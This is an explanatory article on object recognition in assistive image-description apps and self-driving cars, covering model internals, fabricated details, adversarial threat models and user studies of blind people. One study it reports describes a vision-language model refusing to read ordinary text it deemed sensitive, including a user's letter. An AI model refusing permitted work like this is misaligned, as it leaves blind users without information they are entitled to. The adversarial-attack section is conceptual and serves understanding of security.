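# Object recognition in assistive vision and autonomous vehicles: uses, failures and security

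## How does a computer recognise objects and describe a picture?

Object recognition is the part of computer vision that identifies the things in an image. Software uses it to sort photo libraries and inspect parts on production lines. In two other uses, a mistake can injure someone. Phone apps and camera glasses use it to describe photographs, packaging and surroundings to blind and low-vision people. Cars use it to find pedestrians, other vehicles and road signs, either to help a human driver or to drive without one. The person who depends on the output often cannot check it in time, because a blind user cannot compare the description with the scene and a passenger in a driverless car is not driving.

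Nearly all current systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which a training procedure tunes using examples. No engineer writes down what a bicycle looks like, so nobody can read the code and list the cases in which it will go wrong.

### From pixels to features

A digital image is a grid of numbers. A colour photograph 1,000 pixels wide and 1,000 high holds three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, or three million in total. The same cup produces a different grid if the light changes or the camera moves a little. A neural network therefore starts by turning pixels into features, which are numbers that increase when a useful pattern is present.

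Convolutional networks recognise objects using small windows of weights. For example, a window three pixels by three might have −1 in each cell of the left column, 0 in the middle column and +1 in the right. The network lays the window over part of the image, multiplies each weight by the brightness beneath it and adds up the results. On a blank wall of brightness 10, the sum is −30 + 30 = 0. Where darkness (0) on the left meets light (10) on the right, the sum is 30. Sliding the window over the whole picture gives a map of these vertical edges. The next layer slides its own windows over that map and others like it, so it responds to combinations of edges. Much deeper in the network, features respond to wheels or faces.

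During training, the network guesses a label for a picture. A formula called the loss function measures how far the guess is from the label a person gave, and an algorithm adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the loss. This process repeats over a very large number of pictures. The network can learn any pattern that lowers the loss. If most of the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, green texture becomes evidence for "cow", and the network may miss a cow on a beach.

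Many newer systems use a vision transformer instead. The textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes the steps. The encoder, the part of the network that turns an image into features, cuts the image into non-overlapping patches of, say, 16 by 16 pixels and converts each patch's pixel values into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. It then applies self-attention, which recomputes each patch's vector as a weighted mixture of all the patches' vectors, with weights that depend on what the patches contain. After several rounds, the vector for a patch of black rubber also contains information about the car around it. The finished vectors are usually called visual tokens.

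### Four kinds of output

A final stage turns the features into something a person or another program can use. Take a photograph of a street crossing.

Image classification gives one label to the whole picture. The network scores each class on a fixed list and outputs the class with the highest score, so it might label a street scene "street". A classifier with 1,000 classes will give one of those 1,000 names to any picture, even if the object in it is not on the list.

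Object detection finds the objects in an image and gives each one a location box, a class label and a confidence score, such as "pedestrian, 0.91" or "bicycle, 0.64".

Segmentation labels every pixel, so road, kerb and pavement come out as shapes. Pixel labels suit the edges of a road better than boxes do, because a box around a kerb that runs diagonally across the picture would contain mostly other things.

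Image description produces text or speech, such as "A woman with a pushchair is waiting at the crossing." That sentence contains a relation (the pushchair is hers) and an inference (she is waiting) that boxes and labels do not express. Image description also uses an open vocabulary, so it can state things that are not in the picture, such as a traffic light. Researchers often call this error a hallucination; a plainer name is fabricated detail.

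### Scoring a detector

A detector usually proposes far more boxes than there are objects, and most of them have low scores. The system discards any box that scores below the confidence threshold.

To decide whether a surviving box is correct, testers compare it with a box that a person drew around the same object. They compute the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If both boxes measure 10 by 10 units and one sits 2 units to the side of the other, they share 8 × 10 = 80 square units and together cover 100 + 100 − 80 = 120, so the IoU is 80/120, or 0.67. A common rule accepts a detection at 0.5 or above, so this one passes. The same shift lowers the IoU more for smaller boxes, such as those around distant pedestrians. For two 4 by 4 boxes, the IoU is 8/24, or 0.33, which counts as a miss even though the detector found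 the object.

Recall is the share of the real objects that the detector finds. Precision is the share of its detections that are correct. If a test set contains 100 pedestrians, and the detector finds 95 of them and raises 10 false alarms, recall is 95/100 = 0.95 and precision is 95/105, about 0.90.

Changing the threshold tends to raise either precision or recall and lower the other. Raising it might remove 8 of the 10 false alarms along with 15 of the true detections, which would lower recall to 0.80 and raise precision to 80/82, about 0.98. Which setting is better depends on the use. A car that misses a pedestrian may kill someone, while a car that brakes hard for pedestrians who do not exist risks being hit from behind. Neither figure depends on which pedestrians the detector missed. At the original threshold, recall is 0.95 whether the five missed pedestrians are scattered at random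 through the test or are all wheelchair users.

### From labels to sentences

Modern object recognition dates from 2012. Since 2010, a yearly recognition contest with 1,000 classes had been based on ImageNet, a database of more than 14 million hand-labelled images. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, won the 2012 contest with AlexNet, a convolutional network with 60 million weights that they trained on graphics processors. Much of the field soon moved to convolutional networks.

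The next step was to generate captions. In *Show and Tell*, Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2014) joined a vision network to a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time. They trained the pair to give the highest possible probability to the sentence a person had written for each image. They scored the results with BLEU-1, which measures how many of a caption's words also occur in human captions. On the Pascal dataset their system scored 59, against 25 for the best earlier system and about 69 for people. An improved version shared first place with a team from Microsoft Research in a 2015 contest on COCO, then a new set of photographs (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2016). However, a ten-word caption with one wrong noun loses very little on this measure, even if that noun was the one thing the reader needed to know.

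*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, which learned from 400 million pairs of images and text from the internet. CLIP has one encoder that turns images into vectors and another that does the same for text. Training moves the vectors of matching pairs closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart. To recognise an object, CLIP compares the image's vector with the vectors of written class names and picks the closest, so adding a class requires a new phrase but no new labelled photographs.

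Developers then attached image encoders of this sort to large language models, and the resulting models can do several of the older tasks at once. The model in *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) writes captions, reads printed text and draws boxes around the objects it mentions. The one in *Xiaomi-Lens-0 Technical Report* (2026) produces both sentences and pixel masks from a single encoding of the image. When the text reaches an object that needs a mask, the model emits a special token, and its internal state at that point determines which region the mask covers. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) add in *Contrast Where It Matters* that recent models accept sharper images, several images at a time and video, but that they still often describe objects that are not in the image.

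### How a vision-language model writes a description

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. It consists of an image encoder, a language model and a small connector that converts the encoder's visual tokens into the same format as the language model's word vectors.

According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), the encoder in Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, giving a grid of 64 by 64, or 4,096 patches. Averaging neighbouring patches then shrinks the grid to 16 by 16, or 256 visual tokens, so each token represents a square of 56 by 56 pixels. If the expiry date on a milk carton fits inside one or two of those squares, the language model has to recover all the digits from little more than one or two vectors.

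The visual tokens enter the language model together with the user's question, and the model then generates text in the usual way. It computes a score for every entry in its vocabulary, a long list of words and word fragments (called "words" here for simplicity). A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total, so that they all add up to 1. In the notation of *First Logit Boosting* (2026), the probability of word y at step t, given the image v, the prompt x and all the words so far, is p(yₜ | v, x, y₍<ₜ₎). The system picks a word, adds it to the text and repeats the computation for the next one.

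The probabilities for the next word add up to 1 whatever the picture shows, so the model always produces a word, even for a blurred photograph. It can write "the image is too blurred to tell", but only if those words score highest. Each word also becomes input for the words after it, so an early mistake tends to lead to others. If the model wrongly writes "a fork", it may continue with "to the left of the plate", and the description becomes more and more specific about an object that is not there.

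Where does the fork come from in the first place? *Breaking the Illusion* (2026) offers an idealised formula:

p(word | image, text) ∝ p(word | text) × p(image | word)

The first factor is the language prior, which is how likely the word is given the text alone. The second is the visual evidence, which is how well the word fits the picture. The network does not compute the two separately, so this is only a way of thinking about its output. In an invented example, a photograph shows a plate, a knife and a napkin, and the description so far is "a table with a plate, a knife and a". From the text alone, "fork" has a probability of 0.60 and "napkin" 0.10. If the picture fits "napkin" four times as well as "fork", the products are 0.60 × 1 = 0.60 for "fork" and 0.10 × 4 = 0.40 for "napkin", so the network writes "fork". If it fits "napkin" ten times as well, the product for "napkin" rises to 1.00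 and the network writes "napkin". When the visual evidence is weak, the network produces the usual phrase, which sounds right even if it does not match the picture.

Experiments on LLaVA-1.5, an open research model that combines a CLIP image encoder with a language model of the LLaMA family, support much of this account. *NoLan* (2026) tested the image encoder on its own in cases where LLaVA-1.5 had fabricated an object. The encoder's features predicted with high accuracy whether the object was present, so the information was lost at a later stage. In those cases, the model's output probabilities given the picture and text were unusually close to its probabilities given the text alone. On each of three measures, the distance between them was less than half that in cases without a fabrication.

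However, the language prior does not explain everything. Li and colleagues asked the 7-billion-weight version of LLaVA-1.5 yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in a photograph. The benchmark they used deliberately asks about absent objects that often appear alongside the ones present. The model wrongly output "yes" to 453 of 1,500 questions about absent objects, and correctly output "yes" to 1,200 of 1,263 questions about objects that were there. Its recall was therefore 0.95 and its precision 1,200/1,653, or about 0.73, though the precision would change with a different mix of questions.

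Li and colleagues then took a matched set of 136 of these errors and covered the real object on which the model's attention had concentrated. This corrected 23.5% of the wrong answers, while covering an equal area elsewhere corrected 2.2%. So in nearly a quarter of these errors, the answer depended on the wrong part of the picture. A model might, for instance, take a laptop as evidence for a mouse. They also found that attention to the correct region stood out most in the middle layers of the network and that this advantage largely faded towards the output.

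*Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026) tracked about 3,000 object words in 500 LLaVA captions and found that the strength of the model's attention to the image as it wrote each word predicted whether the object was made up. Models can even describe empty images, according to earlier work cited in *Angular Supervision for Visual Object Grounding in Autoregressive Vision-Language Models* (2026).

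LLaVA-1.5 is a small model from 2023, so its error rates are a poor guide to those of 2026 products. But the word-by-word method is still in use. The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* describes a model that uses it, and the training loss for that model is calculated only on the text it produces.

A detector attaches a confidence score to every box it draws around an object. A description is normally plain prose with no scores, so a user can't tell from the wording whether a fork it mentions is really in the picture.

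### Accidents and attacks

Engineers treat accidental failures and deliberate deception as separate problems. Safety here concerns accidental failures, such as when glare hides a pedestrian or a language model adds a likely word, such as "fork", to the description of a picture that doesn't contain one. Security concerns deliberate deception. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology published by the US standards institute NIST, makes a similar distinction. It covers attacks and leaves out flaws, such as plain inaccuracy, that cause failures without an adversary.

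A recall of 0.95 is an average over the pictures in a test set. It gives a fair forecast of accidental failures as long as the real road resembles the test, but not of attacks, because attackers search for or make the rare input on which the network fails and can then use it every time. A system can have an excellent average and still fail on every adversarial example, which is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong.

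The underlying weakness may well be the same, though. A network that relies too much on texture can miss a cow on a beach by accident, and an attacker who learns of that reliance can exploit it.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

Calling a system "hackable" means little without a threat model, a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can do.

Vassilev and colleagues divide attackers' goals into violations of integrity, availability and privacy. An integrity attack makes the system give a wrong output, for example by getting a car to overlook a stop sign. An availability attack keeps the system from answering in time, which can be just as bad for a moving car. A privacy attack extracts information about the model or the data behind it.

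Attackers also differ in how much they know:

- With full knowledge (a white-box attack), they have the model's architecture, its settings and its training data. Few real attackers are in this position. Vassilev and colleagues explain that researchers study it mainly to see how a system holds up against the worst case.
- With partial knowledge (gray-box), they may know the architecture but not the weights, or have the whole model but not its training data.
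- With no knowledge (black-box), they have at most the ability to send the system inputs and look at what comes back. Vassilev and colleagues call these attacks the most practical, since they need only the interface that any user has.

An attacker's capabilities are separate from their knowledge and easy to overlook. Someone who can change pixel values inside a car's computer has far more freedom than someone who can only put an object beside the road, where distance, angle, weather and the camera all interfere with the attack.

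Attacks on the same stop sign can be studied under two different threat models. In the first, a researcher has every weight of the model and edits the image file directly. In the second, a stranger has never had access to the manufacturer's model, cannot query it, and can only attach printed material to the sign. Success under the first threat model shows that the network has a weakness, but it is little evidence that the stranger could succeed unless the attack also transfers, meaning that an adversarial example made for one model also works against another.

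### Who is there to catch the error

Whether a recognition error does harm depends partly on who or what is ready to correct it. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard vocabulary for vehicles from the engineering association SAE International, sorts systems into numbered levels according to the roles intended for the human and the machine. Levels 2 and 4 matter most here.

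At Level 2, the system controls both speed and steering, but the human driver must remain fully engaged in the driving at all times, according to the *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. This is commonly called driver assistance. At Level 4, according to NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, the system is fully responsible for the driving within limited service areas and needs no human driver. This is automated driving, and the same vehicle does not count as Level 4 outside its service area.

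An automation level applies to the feature in use, so one car can operate at different levels on a single trip. The level describes the role a person is expected to play, not what they actually do. SAE International gives the example of a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on. That person still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. Similarly, at Level 2 a human is supposed to check the perception system (the part of the vehicle that turns sensor data into a list of objects, lanes and signs), but may be looking at a phone. NHTSA states that every vehicle on sale in the United States needs the driver's full attention, so this arrangement applies to anyone who buys a car there.

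A blind person using a description app is the last check on its output, as the driver is in a Level 2 vehicle, but lacks the sight needed to do this. In a Level 4 vehicle, no person checks the output, so if the detector misses a pedestrian in one camera frame, only a later frame or another sensor can make up for it.

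## How do blind and low-vision people use image description?

A blind person can find a pot of yoghurt by touch but cannot feel the expiry date. They can photograph the pot and ask for the date using an app that sends the picture to a vision-language model and reads the reply aloud. In *Say It My Way*, Zeraati, Cao and colleagues (2026) recorded a participant making this request with Be My AI, the image-description feature of the phone app Be My Eyes.

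### One request, step by step

The user starts by pointing the camera at the pot. Without sight this is often the hardest part, because the date may be on the far side, outside the frame or out of focus. Be My AI sends the photograph over the internet to a large model, which writes a description of the whole picture. The phone's screen reader, which speaks the text on the screen, then reads the description out. In the versions that Zeraati and colleagues studied, a user could not send a question with the first photograph, and had to wait for the general description before typing or dictating "What is the expiration date?" and hearing the answer. If the date was not in the picture, the user had to move the pot or the phone and try again. The participant with the yoghurt sent several photographs.

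An image description app may send pictures over the internet because the phone struggles to run a suitable model. *VisionAssist* (Çalışkan and Sanchez-Riera, 2026) describes an open-source assistant that its developers first tried to run on the phone. On a device with 8 GB of memory, LLaVA crashed after one or two answers, and a much smaller model kept replying that it could not identify the image. They switched to Google's Gemini model, reached over the internet, which answered in 2 to 4 seconds on ordinary Wi-Fi. This limit is already easing. Google's help page for Pixel phones describes a Scene Description feature in the camera app that can work offline.

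VisionAssist also attaches a fixed instruction to each photograph, which the user never hears. For scenes, the instruction is to describe the picture for a blind person in two or three short sentences. In a test on ten indoor photographs, the model kept to that limit every time. So an app's developer can do much to control the length of an answer with one line of text.

With a live camera, users have to stop and start less often. On 1 October 2026 Google began to release Guided Vision, a setting in Gemini Live, the spoken-conversation mode of its assistant. According to Keverenge's *Gemini Live's camera just became much more useful for accessibility* (2026), the user shares the phone's camera, hears descriptions as they go and can interrupt with questions. If the view is poor, the assistant asks the user aloud to pan right, tilt down or step back. SMARTmania's Czech article *Gemini a asistované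 vidění* gives an example much like the yoghurt one, in which the user asks for help finding a particular pot in the fridge and then asks for its expiry date in the same conversation.

### Asking a person instead

Be My Eyes began in 2015 as a way for blind people to video call sighted volunteers, who look through the phone's camera and answer questions. The volunteers have no training, and by May 2025 there were 8 million of them, according to UploadVR's *Ray-Ban Meta Glasses Can Now Describe What's In View To Blind Wearers*. Aira offers a similar service with trained professional interpreters. Some companies also have their own staff answer calls. In August, Be My Eyes (2026) announced that customers of Tracfone, a US mobile phone company, could reach its trained specialists by live video.

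The main difference between human helpers and AI is that a person can work out what the caller is trying to do. Xie, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Visual Perception*, interviewed 14 blind and low-vision users of Be My AI. One had been looking for something with the lights off, and a sighted helper told her to turn them on. She thought an AI would just have reported a dark room. Eight of the 14 turned to human helpers when they could not aim the camera properly, because Be My AI could report that a picture was blurred or cut off but gave no useful advice on fixing it.

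On the other hand, the model answers immediately, and users can ask it many questions without taking up another person's time. Seven of the interviewees valued being able to ask follow-up questions, which let them rely less on other people. Other studies find the same preference. ZDNet Korea's *AI가 시각장애인 'DIY 설명서' 읽어주면 절반은 틀린다*, a news article on research at Stony Brook University, reports on interviews with 15 blind people about following product manuals. Twelve of them would start with one AI app and switch to another if the description was incomplete or confusing. They used Aira or the Be My Eyes volunteers only when AI had failed completely.

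### How the tools developed

In 2010, before today's question-answering models existed, a research system called VizWiz let a blind person upload a photograph with a recorded question, and people recruited online sent back an answer. The system allowed one question per photograph.

Automatic descriptions were much cruder at first. In 2016 Facebook introduced automatic alt text, which a screen reader speaks in place of a picture. It listed what the software had recognised, such as "Image may contain: two people, smiling, outdoors", which is closer to a classifier's labels than to a description. Microsoft's Seeing AI, a phone app from 2017, had separate modes for tasks such as reading text, identifying products and describing scenes. Google's Lookout followed on Android in 2019.

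Be My Eyes released Be My AI, which used OpenAI's GPT-4, on 25 September 2023. Xie and colleagues call it the first publicly available system of its kind designed for people with visual impairments. As with VizWiz, users could ask about a photo, but they could now ask as many questions as they liked, and the AI answered instead of a person.

The questions people ask have changed. Zeraati and colleagues compared 363 Be My AI conversations with an earlier sample of 495 VizWiz questions. In VizWiz, 44% of the questions were requests to identify something. With Be My AI the figure was about 9%, probably because the opening description had already named the object. About 10% of the Be My AI conversations included a question about where something was, which the VizWiz categories did not cover.

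### What is available in late 2026

On phones, the main change has been from single photographs to a live view. MacRumors (2025) reported in May that Google was rolling out camera sharing with Gemini on iPhones and Android phones. Guided Vision adds spoken help with aiming the camera. Google had done something similar for taking photographs. Its *4 new AI-powered Pixel and Android accessibility updates* describes Guided Frame, which gives spoken directions until the user's face is in the picture and then takes the photo automatically.

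According to Digital Trends' *Guided Vision brings Gemini real-time visual assistance for accessibility*, Google trained Guided Vision with Aira, using tens of thousands of hours of visual interpretation, and more than 1,000 of Aira's testers tried it. The testing was extensive and involved the right people, but it was part of developing the product and doesn't replace an independent trial. The same article notes that Apple had released a comparable feature, Live Recognition, about a year earlier.

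Smart glasses put the camera in the frame, so the wearer does not have to hold a phone and a cane at the same time. In May 2026 Meta set out several changes to its glasses in Meta's *Our AI Wearables Are “Changing the Game” for Disabled People*:

- A wearer can start a hands-free Be My Eyes video call with a chosen friend or relative. Before, the call went to a volunteer.
- A wearer can also call trained support staff at companies including Tesco, Sony, Amtrak and Hilton.
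- On some models, one press of a button can call a volunteer or send Meta's assistant a stored request such as "describe what's around me".
- Other developers can bring their apps to the glasses. Aira's interpreters can see what the wearer's camera sees, and an app called OOrion gives sound feedback that guides the wearer towards an object.

A blind person outdoors listens to traffic and footsteps, and spoken image descriptions compete with those sounds. *Google Gemini features for users with a vision impairment*, from the British charity Guide Dogs, shows a man listening to Gemini through bone-conducting headphones, which leave the ears uncovered.

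### Who uses it, and for what

The best figures come from a 2025 survey of 1,735 US adults by the American Foundation for the Blind, a charity. Hanuschock and Silverman (2026), in *Innovation for Access*, analysed the 622 respondents who had used AI to describe pictures or read text aloud. Of these, 290 were blind or had low vision, which was 79% of the survey's blind and low-vision respondents. The share among all blind and low-vision Americans is probably lower, since people interested in AI are more likely to agree to answer questions about it.

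Of the 290 blind and low-vision users, 93% used image description to read text, the most common use. They also used it to describe photographs (78%), scenes (78%) and details of objects, such as what is in a can (76%). Only 39% used it for video. Fewer sighted users (60%) used it to read text.

The two groups differ more in how often they use it. Among blind and low-vision users, 51% used it at least once a day, compared with 9% of sighted users. The published shares for daily, weekly and rarer use add up to 102% for the first group and 110% for the second, so at least one figure in each set must be wrong, but an error of that size would not close the 42-point gap.

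Four of the participants interviewed by Xie and colleagues checked the colours of their clothes, and five matched outfits, shoes or jewellery. Two checked their make-up. Three found things they had dropped, such as earbuds and a hair tie, usually after working out by ear roughly where the item had landed. Nine took pictures of animals, and one used the app on dog walks because she could not always tell what the dog was doing. Another learned from a description what a friend looked like. A user on social media photographed eggs in a frying pan and asked if there was any shell in them. There was, and the answer gave its position.

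Some of these tasks have a practical result, while others just let people know what is around them. One participant in a study by Zeraati and colleagues scanned the view from her plane window and learned that another plane was parked beside hers. It was the first time she had learned such a thing from a scanned picture.

Interviewees disagreed about how much interpretation a description should contain. Be My AI often added that a dog looked happy or that a room felt cosy. One interviewee wanted only the facts. Another liked having the app's guess as long as she could change it. Several did not trust the app to judge clothes and preferred to ask a sighted person.

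Xie and colleagues interviewed only active users, so their study leaves out people who tried the app and gave up. Their participants also described the product in its first months. But difficulty aiming the camera has remained a complaint. When Hanuschock and Silverman's respondents suggested improvements, the largest group of comments from blind and low-vision users was about accessibility, especially help with aiming, which Guided Vision is meant to provide.

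### Getting the answer you asked for

In a University of Maryland study, Zeraati and colleagues looked at how much control blind users have over what they hear. They brought 11 blind adults into a lab, where each did five tasks with Be My AI, such as finding an exit door or checking a food label. They also taught the participants ways to steer the app's answers. The participants then used the app at home for ten days, sent in at least 22 conversations each and took part in a final interview. The study collected 418 conversations, 55 from the lab and 363 from daily life.

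In daily life, the median user typed or dictated 10 words per conversation and got 160 back. At an ordinary speaking pace of 150 words a minute, that is over a minute of listening, although many screen-reader users listen much faster. Someone listening has to wait for the one useful line in a long answer, which a sighted reader could find by skimming. Six of the 11 objected strongly that they could not ask their question at the start. One, who was looking for her keys in an unfamiliar room, knew her question before she took the picture but had to sit through information she did not want.

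The steering techniques varied a lot in how natural people found them:

- Asking for less detail was easy to understand, and six people used it at home. One kept repeating the formula "Tell me only about ... and nothing else around it".
- Stating a purpose, as in "I follow a low carb diet. Is this a good food for me?", took practice. Two people who doubted its value in the lab later named it as a favourite.
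- Breaking a task into small questions was something participants mostly came up with themselves, and nine did it. A woman making bread asked separately about several aspects of the dough.
- Describing the wanted object by its appearance, such as a keychain that is green and round, appealed to ten of the 11 in the lab. It turned up in under 7% of the conversations at home. The catch is that the user has to know what the thing looks like, and one participant was unsure about her own keychain.

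People mostly just asked a question. One person said special techniques would not come naturally to her and compared using the app to searching on Google.

Be My AI also made objects hard to locate because it gave their positions in the picture, such as "top left of the image". VisionAssist instructs the model to answer in the same way. To use such a position, a blind person has to remember how they were holding the phone and work out which direction to reach. Participants preferred directions from their own hand or from a landmark such as a laptop. One got better answers by explaining that she was blind and could not see what was in the frame. Another photographed her hand touching a bottle and asked which way to move it.

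The app did not save any of this between conversations, so a user who always wanted short answers had to ask each time. Participants suggested a "hurry" mode, or an overview first with details on request. Meta's glasses already have a lasting setting for length. They give short answers by default, and an option called Detailed Responses, announced in May 2025, makes the answers longer.

In October 2026 the press reported on *Say It My Way*, a study that had been presented in April and covers versions 6.0 to 6.3 of the app. Mirchandani (2026), in *AI can describe a picture, but it still struggles to understand*, wrote on 23 October that University of Maryland researchers had found Be My AI's answers long and often beside the point. The university's own article, Robinson (2026), *App’s AI ‘Eyes’ for Blind Users Fall Short*, names the study's researchers and gives the same figures of 11 participants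 and 418 conversations.

The headlines are also more negative than the data. Of the 363 conversations at home, 286 were fairly short and ended with the user reporting success. But users could judge success only by what they knew, so they could have counted a plausible wrong answer as a success (a few participants did accept wrong readings of microwave and washing-machine controls). Conditions were also fairly easy, as participants were not in a hurry in 85% of the conversations and were in familiar places in 88%. They also had a quota to fill, which may have led them to choose easy occasions.

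### Travel, and what the makers warn against

Getting around is harder than reading a label, and many blind people want help with it. The American Foundation for the Blind's *AFB Research Reveals Attitudes Toward and Reach of AI* (2026) reports that 74% of blind people were enthusiastic about the development of autonomous vehicles, compared with 41% of sighted people. Of the blind people who had used one, only 49% found it fully accessible.

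Three of the 14 people Xie and colleagues interviewed used Be My AI to find their bearings on foot. One read gate numbers at an airport, another followed signs to the transport area, and a third used it when she was disoriented in her own neighbourhood. A person can ask for this kind of help while standing still, but six interviewees said that single photographs captured too little for actual navigation. One of the six guessed that a ten-minute task would take thirty minutes.

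Participants insisted that the app could not replace a cane or a guide dog. One said a description might mention stairs ahead, but she also needed to know how far away they were, whether they went up or down and whether there was a railing. She gets that information from a cane or a dog as she moves. A participant in the Maryland study would not use the app in the street because it would distract her from her surroundings.

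Photo descriptions are too slow to use for crossing a road. VisionAssist needed 2 to 4 seconds to answer, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels 28 to 56 metres, and the phone still has to read the answer aloud. A live camera shortens the delay, but the user still hears a description of a moment that has passed.

The makers of image-description tools warn users about the tools' limits. Be My AI's terms state that it is not intended as a mobility aid. Google says Guided Vision is not a medical device, a mobility aid or a replacement for a cane, and warns users not to rely on it for navigation or detecting obstacles. UploadVR reports that Meta's terms tell users not to rely on its assistant's responses.

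The marketing is less careful than the terms. Meta's May 2026 page features a blind veteran who uses the glasses to navigate airports. It also promotes OOrion as an app that detects obstacles and helps people move around "independently and with confidence". A buyer who reads that page but not the terms could easily misjudge what the glasses are safe for.

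## How often are the descriptions wrong, and can a blind user tell?

Users' own reports of success, such as those in the Maryland study, can't show how often descriptions are wrong. To measure that, a sighted person has to compare the descriptions with the pictures. Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for two weeks of everyday use in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*.

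### Two weeks of everyday use

Twenty blind and low-vision people, aged 19 to 75, took part between October and December 2024. All had used image-description apps before. The researchers gave them VisionPal, an app they had built on OpenAI's GPT-4o because commercial apps don't let outsiders collect usage data. The user took a photograph, received a one-sentence description, kept short to encourage questions, and could then ask about the picture. Afterwards the user answered a brief survey about how satisfied they were and how much they trusted the information. The participants used the app 551 times and asked at least one question in 375 of those uses.

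The researchers then checked the app's output against the photographs. About 92% of the opening descriptions contained nothing false, and four contained two or more errors. In an earlier diary study by the same group, only 32% of an older captioning model's descriptions received full marks, although the marking was somewhat different.

The follow-up answers were much worse. Participants asked 549 questions that could be answered from the photograph. The app answered 311 of them correctly (57%), gave correct but incomplete answers to 35, and gave false information in answer to 122 (22%). It refused to answer another 59, ignored 4 and broke down on 18. Excluding those last 81 questions, 26% of the app's answers contained false information.

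Part of this gap comes from the scoring. A description lost marks for stating something false but not for leaving something out, so "a bottle of tablets" would score full marks. A description could also mention any detail in the image, whereas a question about the tablets' strength requires one particular number or a statement that the model can't find it. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues suspect that training these models on human ratings also contributes, because it may reward a plausible answer over "I'm not sure", but they did not test that idea.

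Reading text was the most common request and the least reliable. Of 156 questions about text or graphics, the app answered 64 correctly or partly correctly, gave false information on 54 and refused 28. Nearly half of the answers it attempted therefore contained an error. The errors were small and plausible, such as a wrong cooking time or address, or 200 mg instead of 100 mg. The app did better on questions about visual features like colour, answering 77% fully correctly.

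Most of the model's refusals to read text came when it treated the content as sensitive, but it was inconsistent. It declined to read one participant's letter but transcribed another's in full, including his salary payments. When text was unreadable, the model tended to give a confident answer rather than refusing.

Participants nevertheless rated their trust at 3.76 out of 5 on average and their satisfaction at 4.13. Only 26 of the 446 completed surveys included one of the two lowest trust ratings, typically when the user had found out about a mistake. In one case, a friend saw blue mould on a cheese that the app had described as free of it. The ratings therefore reflect the errors that users discovered. One participant gradually stopped checking answers after a run of accurate ones.

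The participants were experienced users, and the researchers had told them not to base critical decisions on the app alone, so the study is weak evidence about beginners. It also tested only one model, an August 2024 version, with a very short instruction. A commercial app with instructions for handling uncertainty could do better.

### Blurred, badly framed and rotated photographs

Blind users often cannot tell whether a photograph is good, and the diary study did not measure how much poor photographs affect the descriptions. Garg, Tang and colleagues (2025) measured this for packaged products in *It's trained by non-disabled people*. They took photographs from VizWiz, a service that let blind people send in a picture with a question, and kept those showing a single product that sighted people could still identify. This left 729 photographs without defects and 1,130 with blur, bad framing,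 rotation or, rarely, some other problem.

For each picture, the researchers recorded the product, brand and variety, for example kidney beans, Great Value, light red. They then had four vision-language models describe every picture. Two of the models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, are commercial. Anyone can download the other two, Meta's Llama 3.2 90B and the Allen Institute for AI's Molmo 72B. The researchers judged all 7,436 descriptions by hand, without knowing which model had written each one. They accepted misspellings but not factual errors, such as "grilled chicken" for fried chicken.

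The table gives the percentage of products that each model identified correctly.

| Defect in the photograph | Photographs | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 98.4 | 95.9 | 86.3 | 87.1 |
| Any defect | 1,130 | 74.9 | 71.3 | 44.1 | 36.4 |
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3 | 79.7 | 50.4 | 50.4 |
| Bad framing only | 250 | 84.0 | 76.0 | 56.4 | 50.8 |
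| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1 | 87.3 | 70.9 | 36.4 |
| Blur and bad framing | 242 | 71.5 | 67.4 | 35.5 | 35.1 |
| Blur and rotation | 75 | 57.3 | 66.7 | 36.0 | 18.7 |
| Bad framing and rotation | 146 | 75.3 | 71.9 | 47.3 | 28.8 |
| All three | 132 | 63.6 | 63.6 | 26.5 | 16.7 |

GPT-4.1 got about one product in 60 wrong on the clean photographs and one in four on the flawed ones. Nearly 60% of the flawed photographs had more than one defect, so the lower rows of the table describe common cases.

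Garg and colleagues also report the effect as a change in odds, meaning the number of right answers for each wrong one. Blur alone cut GPT-4.1's odds of a correct answer by 93%, from about 56 to 1 to slightly under 4 to 1, which means it still got 79% of blurred pictures right.

A small movement of the phone can determine whether a model identifies an object. Three models failed to identify a box of Mucinex, a cough medicine, in a photograph where it was blurred and turned on its side, with half of the "M" outside the frame. All three identified it in another photograph that was just as blurred and rotated but showed the whole "M". A sighted person would see the cut-off letter and take another photo. In the survey that Garg and colleagues ran alongside the test, only six of 86 blind and low-vision people felt very or extremely confident that they knew why a photo wasn't good enough when an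 app rejected it.

The two downloadable models lost the most accuracy. This is a drawback for users who want privacy, because a model that runs on their own computer does not have to send the picture to a company. The researchers ran both models in a compressed form to fit their hardware, which may have reduced accuracy slightly, but hardly enough to explain the gap.

The percentages don't translate directly into error rates at home. Garg and colleagues left out every photograph that people could not identify, and those would presumably have lowered the scores. On the other hand, VizWiz dates from 2010, and newer phones may take sharper pictures. The four models are from 2024 and 2025, so the table doesn't show how the apps on sale in late 2026 would score. Better models may cope with more blur, but no model can read letters outside the frame, so it can only guess or ask for another photograph.

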